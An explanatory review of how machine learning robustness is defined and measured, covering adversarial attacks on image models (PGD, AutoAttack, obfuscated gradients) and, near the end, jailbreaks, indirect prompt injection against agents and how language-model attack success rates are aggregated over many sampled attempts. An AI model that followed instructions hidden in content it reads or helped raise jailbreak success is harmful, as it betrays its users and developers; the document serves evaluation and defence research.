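# Notions of model robustness, and how exploratory analysis and KPIs compare models on them

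## What robustness means and how models are compared on it

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. The change might be a new camera, a reworded question, a new mix of patients at a clinic, or an opponent who designs inputs to make the model fail. Developers normally test a trained model on examples held back from the training data. The share of these unaltered examples that the model gets right is its clean accuracy. Because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training data, clean accuracy measures performance only under familiar conditions.

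Two models can do equally well on that test and then fail in different ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. The versions had the same design and training set, and differed only in the random numbers that set the starting point for the last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities of disease match its actual frequency, on the four camera types in the training data. Their calibration diverged on a fifth camera type that was absent from training, so a clinic using that camera would have received more or less accurate probabilities depending on the random numbers used.

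The same team retrained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across runs. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Newer systems show similar gaps. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), five of seven medical language models clustered at 97.5% accuracy on cleanly written cases. When the researchers presented the same clinical content with the noise, emotional language and contradictory reports of a real consultation, the models' scores on a stress index ranged from 0.64 to 4.98. The researchers created this index for the study, so the 7.8-fold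 range does not show that one model is 7.8 times safer than another. Still, a statistical test found clear differences between the models under stress but not in their baseline accuracy.

### A definition with four parts

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and judged the notion of robustness "ill-defined". Even "performance", which robustness is supposed to protect, meant accuracy in some papers and running time in others.

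Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, proposed a definition broad enough to cover most of these uses. On their account robustness is a relation, and a claim about it has four parts. The robustness target is the thing that should stay stable, usually the model's performance. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the input or the population that the data come from. The domain of changes is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the model stops counting as robust. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

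d(T, T given do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M = m), borrowed from the study of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to m, as an experimenter would, instead of waiting for that value to occur.

Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Suppose a hospital group developed such a model on one make of X-ray machine and owns five others. The four parts of the definition are then the target, which is accuracy; the modifier, which is the machine; the domain of changes, which is the five other machines; and the tolerance, which is set at 3 percentage points. In this invented example, accuracy is 92% on the original machine and 91%, 91%, 90%, 90% and 86% on the others. The model is not robust under the definition, because its accuracy falls by 6 points on one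 machine.

The words "for every" make the definition strict, because a rare machine counts as much as a common one and a single outlier is enough to make the claim false. Freiesleben and Grote intend this strictness. They contrast robustness with measuring uncertainty, which gives likely scenarios more weight and can therefore produce a reassuring figure even when the domain includes an unlikely disaster.

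Filling in the parts of a robustness claim requires knowing what the model is for. A domain that contained every possible change would be useless, since any model does badly on some population of data. Tolerance also depends on the model's use, and Freiesleben and Grote would allow a clinical model much less change than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. For a similar reason, *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) does not set one universal margin for acceptable changes in accuracy or fairness.

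Choosing which property should stay stable takes as much care as choosing how much it may change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and its examples show why the property that matters is not always accuracy. In a filter that picks out videos safe for children, letting a harmful video through does more damage than blocking a harmless one. A shop that looks for thieves may accept false alarms if it catches most of the thefts. A single change in lighting could double one kind of error and leave the other steady, so a shop and a children's channel could disagree about whether the same results show a robust system.

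### Which changes count, and how to add them up

Most notions of robustness in the literature differ in which changes they allow and how they summarise the results over those changes.

Notions of robustness differ widely in the changes they consider. An attacker may choose the most damaging change from a permitted set, such as slight adjustments to an image's pixels. Changes may also be random, as with sensor noise or typing errors, or a tester may reword a question while keeping its meaning. The cases a model meets in use may be distributed differently from those in its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. The model may also meet a category, combination or type of attack that was absent from its training data. Freiesleben and Grote remark that protection against attackers matters a great deal for a self-driving car but hardly at all for an epidemiologist estimating the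 spread of a virus. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) warn that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to the others.

The choice of summary can matter just as much. Across the five X-ray machines, average accuracy is 89.6%, a drop of 2.4 points, which is within the tolerance. The minimum is 86%, a drop of 6 points, which is outside it. The share of changes survived is four out of five. All three summaries come from the same five measurements, and a vendor, a regulator and a hospital manager could each pick a different one without stating anything false.

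Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, showed that these summaries can be derived from one quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn change to an input leaves the model's answer the same. They apply a function to each input's probability, then average the results over inputs. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the average probability. If it returns 1 when the probability is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, the result is an all-or-nothing score, which suits safety guarantees. A photograph that keeps its label under 19 of 20 equally likely noise patterns contributes 0.95 to the average and 0 to the all-or-nothing score.

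*Probabilistic robustness*, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) introduced, requires a model to withstand most changes but lets it fail on a small fixed proportion. It is meant to avoid the drawbacks of training against the worst possible change, which tends to lower clean accuracy and can require far more data. The paper contains a proof that, for some classes of problem, allowing failure on even a tiny proportion of changes removes nearly all of these drawbacks, though this does not guarantee the same benefit on any particular dataset. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places the idea between an average-case approach that is accurate but brittle and a worst-case approach that is robust but conservative.

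The choice of summary statistic can affect which model comes out ahead. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested language models on many equivalent formulations of each question and recorded the share of formulations on which a model succeeded. It then plotted a curve, R(τ), showing the proportion of questions on which that share was at least τ. Across all models, accuracy and the share of questions answered reliably gave similar rankings. Among models only a few points apart, however, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share in 40 comparisons (24% of those counted), and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 40. Which part of the curve matters depends on whether a user can retry until one answer is good or needs the right answer every time.

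Averaging over several kinds of change can also hide differences between models. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) put health models with similar leaderboard scores through five stress tests, which included missing images, changed formats and altered distractors, and averaged the results into one robustness score between 0 and 1. The models reacted quite differently to the tests. A single mean makes models easy to rank, but a model that handles a changed format perfectly and fails without its image can get the same mean as one that is mediocre at both.

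### Small drop or high level?

Freiesleben and Grote's formula measures change from a starting point, so a model that starts badly and stays bad counts as robust. Some researchers accept this. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call robustness "orthogonal to performance" and count a consistent model as robust even if it does very poorly on both training and test data. Tibo and colleagues base their framework on the same separation, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is "maximally robust".

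Many practical claims instead use the level of performance after the change, regardless of how well the model did before it. One example from Owotogbe and colleagues requires an image classifier to maintain a specified minimum accuracy when the images contain random noise of a stated severity. The invented X-ray model passes a rule that accuracy must be at least 85% on every machine, even though it fails a rule that accuracy may fall by no more than 3 points on any machine.

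A classifier that always gives the same answer can pass as robust whether robustness means a small drop in accuracy or accuracy above a set minimum. Suppose an X-ray model reports "no COVID" for every picture. If half of the test patients have the disease, it scores 50% on all six machines. Its accuracy doesn't drop, so the formula rates it as perfectly robust to a change of machine, though it fails any sensible minimum. At a hospital where only 5% of patients have COVID, the same classifier scores 95% on every machine and also meets the 85% minimum, without detecting a single case. The problem is using accuracy as the target. If the target were the share of sick patients found, the classifier would score zero at both hospitals.

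If the share of patients with COVID rises from 5% to 30%, the constant classifier's answers don't change, but its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. It is perfectly robust if the target is the model's answers, as in the measure of Tibo and colleagues, but very fragile if the target is accuracy and the domain of changes includes the mix of patients. Calling such a classifier "robust" is therefore almost uninformative without naming the target and the domain.

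Drop-type scores are nevertheless common, often as ratios. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a robustness score that divides accuracy on changed data by clean accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides an AI agent's accuracy under faults by its baseline accuracy and caps the result at 1. The cap deals with gains in accuracy, which also cause a problem in Freiesleben and Grote's formula. If d is ordinary distance, an X-ray machine that raised accuracy from 92% to 97% would break a tolerance of 3 points, even though accuracy improved. Ratios can also hide differences between models. A model that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 50% to 45% both score 0.9, but the second loses fewer percentage points and the first is still far more accurate after the change.

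Some definitions require both properties. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), written for engineers, considers a cost that depends on an uncertain factor, as a radar's positioning error depends on the radar's location. In a robust system, the cost must change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the factor, and it must stay below a ceiling. The constant classifier meets the first requirement but fails the second if the cost includes missed patients.

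Tibo and colleagues insist on separating the two properties, but they also give an inequality that relates them. If a model has clean accuracy a, the changes alter the true answer in at most a fraction e of cases, and the model's answer changes with probability s, then its accuracy after the changes is at least a − e − s. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy keeps at least 84% if the changes alter 1% of the true answers and 5% of the model's answers. For the constant classifier, s is zero, so the inequality guarantees only that its already poor accuracy falls by at most e.

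Freiesleben and Grote are closer to those who judge robustness by the level of performance after a change than their formula suggests. They treat good performance on data like the training data as "necessary, though not sufficient" for robustness, and see little point in analysing the robustness of a model that lacks it. Whether robustness is then anything more than good generalisation is a separate dispute. When choosing between two models, the level deserves more weight than the drop in performance, because users are affected by all the errors a model makes after the change. The drop is more useful for diagnosis, since a large one shows that the change is causing the errors, rather than the difficulty of the task. Reporting performance on both clean and changed data gives readers the level and lets them calculate the drop.

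### From test scores to a comparison

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two models, A and B, on the same 1,000 unaltered items. A answers 940 correctly and B answers 910, so A's clean accuracy is 94% and B's is 91%.

Those percentages were measured on 1,000 items, but the developer wants to know about the much larger population of items the models will process. The population quantity that a measured figure should estimate is called its estimand. If the 1,000 items are a random draw from the population, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.5 points for A and ±1.8 points for B. But that population consists of unaltered items, so neither figure estimates robustness.

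A fair comparison of two models' robustness must estimate the same quantity, or estimand, for both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Concluding that the new treatment is better means generalizing beyond the people in the trial and assuming that three-year survival is a fair measure of "better", when side effects and cost might matter too. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the estimands would have differed, and adding patients would not have made the comparison valid. Testing model A under light noise and model B under heavy noise would be the same mistake. The mismatch is subtler when testers search for harmful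 changes. The estimand is the model's performance under the worst allowed change, but the test records only its performance under the worst change the testers found, so a less thorough search makes the model look more robust than it is.

Deciding what to measure usually requires exploratory analysis, which is open-ended inspection of detailed results to find patterns and form hypotheses. For models A and B, an analyst could start with the items that A gets wrong and B gets right, and look for what they have in common. A confirmatory test then checks a hypothesis fixed beforehand, using data that was not used to form it.

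Exploratory and confirmatory analysis need separate data because a search through enough patterns will turn up something by luck. D'Amour and colleagues tested a second set of ten models, which classified skin conditions, to see whether their accuracies varied more within particular skin types than sampling noise would explain. Noise could explain the variation in three of the four types they examined. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, meaning that noise alone would produce at least that much variation only 3% of the time. But with four independent tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is about 11%. The team rightly labelled the finding exploratory. A confirmatory test would use new photographs of that skin type and a question set in advance.

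A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number with a fixed definition, chosen in advance to compare models or decide whether one is acceptable. Before testing, the hospital group could have chosen as its KPI the largest drop in accuracy on any of the five machines, with a limit of 3 points. The X-ray model would then have failed on the machine where it scored 86%, and nobody could have switched to the average afterwards.

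## Worst-case changes to a single input

A picture can be altered in too many ways to test a model on all of them, whereas a hospital group can test a model on all five of its other X-ray machines. Even a thumbnail photograph contains thousands of colour values, and an attacker who can edit them can choose a combination that makes the model fail. An adversarial example is an input changed so that the model gives a wrong answer but a person would still give the right one.

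In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% when a simple attack could shift each pixel's brightness by up to 30% of the full range.

Robustness claims of this kind depend on a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and which changes they may make. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attacker can't look inside the model and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

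The permitted changes usually have a maximum size, written ε. The most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so a colour value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the overall distance between the original and changed images, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the rest barely change.

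### Searching for the most harmful change

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's goal and the developer's goal as one formula, the worst-case loss:

ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the change. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. For each input, the maximum is the loss under the most harmful change of size at most ε, and E averages these losses over inputs. A model can therefore do terribly on a few photographs and still have a low average. Adversarial training means training the model to make ρ small, by attacking the training images and teaching the model to classify the attacked versions correctly.

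Finding the exact maximum for a large network takes too much computation, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient ascent on the loss, which researchers usually call projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the permitted range around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
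3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then perhaps start again from another random point.

One round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes only a single step, of size ε.

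PGD can get stuck at a harmful change that isn't the most harmful one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. The researchers acknowledged that isolated, more harmful changes could still exist.

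A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on how many steps the attack takes. Their CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. The model was the same each time, so the drop of more than 10 points from the one-step attack to 20-step PGD came entirely from a better search for changes that cause errors.

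### Robust accuracy, attack success and the smallest harmful change

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of items that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An item that the model gets wrong before any attack counts as a failure.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compute the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of images the model classified correctly before the attack that it misclassifies afterward. In tests of language models, the denominator of the ASR is instead the number of attack goals tried.

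In the invented comparison of models A and B, the developer now attacks the 1,000 items at one fixed ε, with these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 940 | 910 |
| Still correct after the attack | 420 | 560 |
| Robust accuracy | 42% | 56% |
| ASR | 520/940 = 55% | 350/910 = 38% |

B does better on both measures. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), but a model can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. A model with 60% clean accuracy and an ASR of 20% has a robust accuracy of 48%. One with 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 45% has a robust accuracy of about 52%, so it gets more items right under attack even though it loses a larger share of the items it originally got right.

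The identity holds only if the model still misclassifies every item it got wrong before the change. Zimmerli and colleagues sometimes had to estimate ASR from overall accuracies because they lacked the original versions of the attacked images. When they checked this estimate on 684 combinations of model and attack, it understated the true ASR by 3.09 percentage points on average, because models correctly classified some attacked images whose originals they had misclassified.

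A third measure is the size of the smallest harmful change, which for one item is the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ that produce a wrong answer. It is zero if the answer was already wrong. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of items for which this size is larger than ε. The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at clean accuracy and never rises.

A's curve starts at 94% and B's at 91%. At the ε that the developer tested, A is at 42% and B at 56%. The curves must therefore cross somewhere in between, so the ranking depends on ε, and a developer who picks ε after seeing both curves can rank either model first.

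Testing at a single ε can also miss a sharp drop in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit model against changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. Its accuracy held up to that limit and dropped sharply soon after. Every model's accuracy eventually collapses as ε grows, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

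If ε is too large for the models being compared, they all score close to zero and the test can't separate them. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether models that process images more like humans are harder to attack. Most of their 118 models had no special protection, so they set ε to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 to spread out the scores. Average scores for human-like behaviour had a statistically significant correlation with robust accuracy at the smallest ε but not at the two larger ones.

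### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack proves that an item is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed a harmful change, so the robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows.

Certified methods prove, for individual items, that no permitted change can make the answer wrong. The share of items with such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because items without one may still be safe. If a classifier gets 400 of 1,000 items wrong under attack and has proofs for its correct answers on 350, its true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

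Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain certificates, by building a new classifier around an existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, and returns the answer that the existing classifier gives most often. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies barely changes, so each answer's share of the votes can change only by a limited amount. When the winning answer leads by more than that amount, no shift of that size can overturn it. An answer with 99% of the votes can therefore withstand a larger shift than one with 60%.

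The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original. It holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because the vote shares come from a finite number of noisy copies.

Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often significantly underestimate a model's robustness, especially if the developer did not train the model with certification in mind. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) judged that provable defences could not yet match the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the changes to the input were large.

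A's 42% and B's 56% are both upper bounds on robust accuracy. With 1,000 items, the sampling error on each is about ±3 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap. But the gap could arise because something about B's design hinders the attack's search, in which case B's true robust accuracy could be far below 56% and even below A's. Testing more items with the same attack would not reveal this.

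### Defences that only defeated the test

This problem had misled much of the field by 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine methods from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but the harmful changes still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits set in the original papers.

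One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so there is no slope for PGD to follow. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

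Athalye and colleagues ran the model with its real encoding but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 30%. A model adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same comparison, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

Two other defences failed for different reasons. PixelDefend used a second network to clean up each image before classification. Its developers dismissed the idea of attacking the whole system because gradients were so hard to compute through the clean-up step. They reported 46% accuracy under attack, which fell to 9% when Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient. The other defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they called a stronger one "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy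 to 0% by averaging the gradient over many random resizings.

The same paper lists five signs that a search is failing:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some items;
- random guessing finds harmful changes where the gradient finds none;
- raising ε does not raise the success rate.

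Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its developers' own results. Adversarial examples made for a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

Researchers then began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The signs don't cover every case of obfuscated gradients, so their absence doesn't prove robustness. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that the list might be incomplete.

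Their more demanding advice was to use adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after seeing the finished defence. They also recommended running several attacks and counting an item as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 items under one attack and on a different 30 under another. Reporting only one attack gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the model has failed on 60 items, so the correct figure is 40%.

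### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may put different amounts of effort into attacking two models. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. They began with two weaknesses of PGD, the first being its fixed step size. Their version starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

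The other weakness lay in the usual loss function, cross-entropy. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves all the model's answers unchanged, but it can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that such scaling can't affect:

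DLR = −(zᵧ − max z of the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator of the fraction is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies both by 1,000, so the ratio doesn't change.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: the improved PGD with each of the two losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image; and Square Attack, a black-box method that uses up to 5,000 queries per image instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it lowered the figure by more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest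 possible attack.

RobustBench is a public ranking built on AutoAttack. It fixes the limit for each dataset, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The organisers rerun the test, and if anyone finds a better attack, they publish the lower figure beside AutoAttack's. They exclude three kinds of model that tend to hinder standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These exclusions make the ranking more reliable, but they leave out some designs that might work.

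The late-2020 rankings on the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of robustness. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. One published defence scored 93.79% and 0.26%. The top entry had lower clean accuracy, at 91.10%, but its robust accuracy was 65.87%. A model from Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, close to the 45.8% they had reported three years earlier, so their original test was fairly thorough.

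Standard tests still catch mistaken claims of robustness. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models from their study because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. All seven used a component that imitates part of the visual system, and earlier work had reported that this component made models more robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that altered or masked gradients inflated those results.

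### Progress since, and its limits

The best CIFAR-10 score in RobustBench rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Much of the gain came from very large models that industrial labs trained at great expense. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues then trained a model on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

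The same team asked how far this approach could go. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula for the loss. With ideal synthetic data it has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

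Part of the explanation is that some of the attacked images were invalid tests. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the correct class, or if one human did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. Some no longer showed any clear object, and others looked like a different one, such as a horse that resembled another animal. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

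Three human judges, all from the team, are too few to establish the exact number, but the finding undermines the assumption behind robust accuracy that a change of up to 8/255 leaves the correct label intact. When a model resists subtle changes, the attack sometimes succeeds by altering what the picture shows. The model is then counted as wrong, though its answer may be correct for the altered image.

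Zimmerli and colleagues studied the effect of scale with a different kind of attack, testing 36 image models against random changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and artistic renderings. The models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower with a model ten times as large. DINOv2-G had the lowest average ASR, at 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to matching it, which the researchers took as a sign that careful data selection matters more than quantity.

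These rates can't be compared with RobustBench scores. Zimmerli and colleagues applied prepared changes without limiting their size, and they did not search for the most harmful change to each image. A model with an ASR of 10.3% in their test could have a much higher ASR under AutoAttack.

### Are tiny changes realistic?

Critics object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes tiny. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter needs it to remain recognisable, and a visible pattern across it may not prevent that. The masks in Zimmerli and colleagues' study were easy to see, yet six human participants classified more than 93% of the masked images correctly at every level of opacity. Several models did much worse even with the faintest mask. A limit on pixel changes excludes attacks like these, and the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggest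 that it also allows some changes it should exclude.

Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and point to uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret and helping them withstand other kinds of change. Their claim that it is necessary is convincing when an attacker controls the pixels. Anyone who can paste a large pattern over an image can also make a tiny adjustment, so a model that fails under tiny adjustments is unsafe against that person. Withstanding tiny adjustments is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection when an attacker's changes follow another measure of size.

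A related complaint is that attackers rarely know a model's parameters. Knowing them does help an attacker. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against a 7-step white-box attack, but 64.2% when the attacker had to prepare the images on a separately trained copy. Athalye and colleagues reply that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker submit queries and know the design and training method, which a developer can't count on keeping secret. White-box testing also gives the attacker the parameters, so the developer's conclusion still applies if they leak.

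The test's importance therefore depends on who can alter the inputs. If A and B were screening pictures that strangers upload, B's 14-point lead under attack would be a good reason to choose it, provided that adaptive attacks confirmed the lead. If the model were sorting photographs from the developer's own cameras and nobody could tamper with them, A's 3-point lead in clean accuracy would matter more.

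## Attack success rates for language models and agents

A limit on pixel changes has no natural counterpart for a chatbot, because people can phrase a request however they like. An attacker wants a reply that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a crime, and a prompt that gets one is called a jailbreak. Agents are language models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. They also face indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads and follows while doing a task for someone else.

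Testers probe for both kinds of failure by attacking the system themselves, which is known as red teaming. They usually summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attack goals judged to have been met. An ASR means little without the number of attempts per goal and the judge used to decide success, because changing either can reverse which of two models ranks higher.

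### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who used the medical trial to explain estimands, treat ASR as a measurement of something that a tester has to define first. The definition has four parts:

- the success criterion, which settles what replies would count as failures if a perfect judge could read them all;
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often;
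- the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources and the model's settings;
- the aggregation, which is the rule for turning the results of single attempts into one overall figure.

Together these define the attack success probability α, which is a population quantity. An actual test replaces the distribution of goals with a list of written requests and the perfect judge with a real one. The real judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. The resulting ASR is an estimate of α.

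To support a claim about which system is safer, two ASRs must have comparable estimands, as in the medical trial, and each must be a valid measurement of its own estimand. Even valid measurements are of little use if the success criterion is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion under which a reply is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Two laboratories using it could agree on every verdict and still learn nothing about safety.

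The same test results can give different attack success rates (ASRs), depending on how the attempts are aggregated. In a hypothetical test, a tester tries each of three prompt templates once on each of ten goals. Template 1 works for goals 1, 2 and 3, template 2 for goals 3, 4 and 5, and template 3 only for goal 6. Seven of the 30 attempts succeed, or 23%. The best single template meets 30% of the goals, and at least one template works for 60% of them. Some papers use "Top-1 ASR" for the best single template's rate, and others use it for the share of goals met by at least one template. The 30% may also overstate how well the best template would do on new goals, because the tester picked it using its results on these ten.

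### One attempt or many

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one minute and a harmful answer the next. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

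With p at 1%, 392 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 98%.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The developers of a jailbreak method reported an ASR of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established gradient-guided method. They scored the established method on one reply per goal. For their own method, they collected eight replies under each of 49 settings of the model, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and counted the goal as met if that reply passed the judge. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single reply is harmful, while the 89% estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies is. The new method may well be better, but that can't be concluded from these two figures. A closer comparison would have given the established method 392 tries too, using the prompts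 it generated on the way to its final one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, with 49 replies per request under every setting. The ASR for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the ASR for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Such a small increase hardly changes the ASR for a single reply, but it makes at least one success in 49 replies much more likely.

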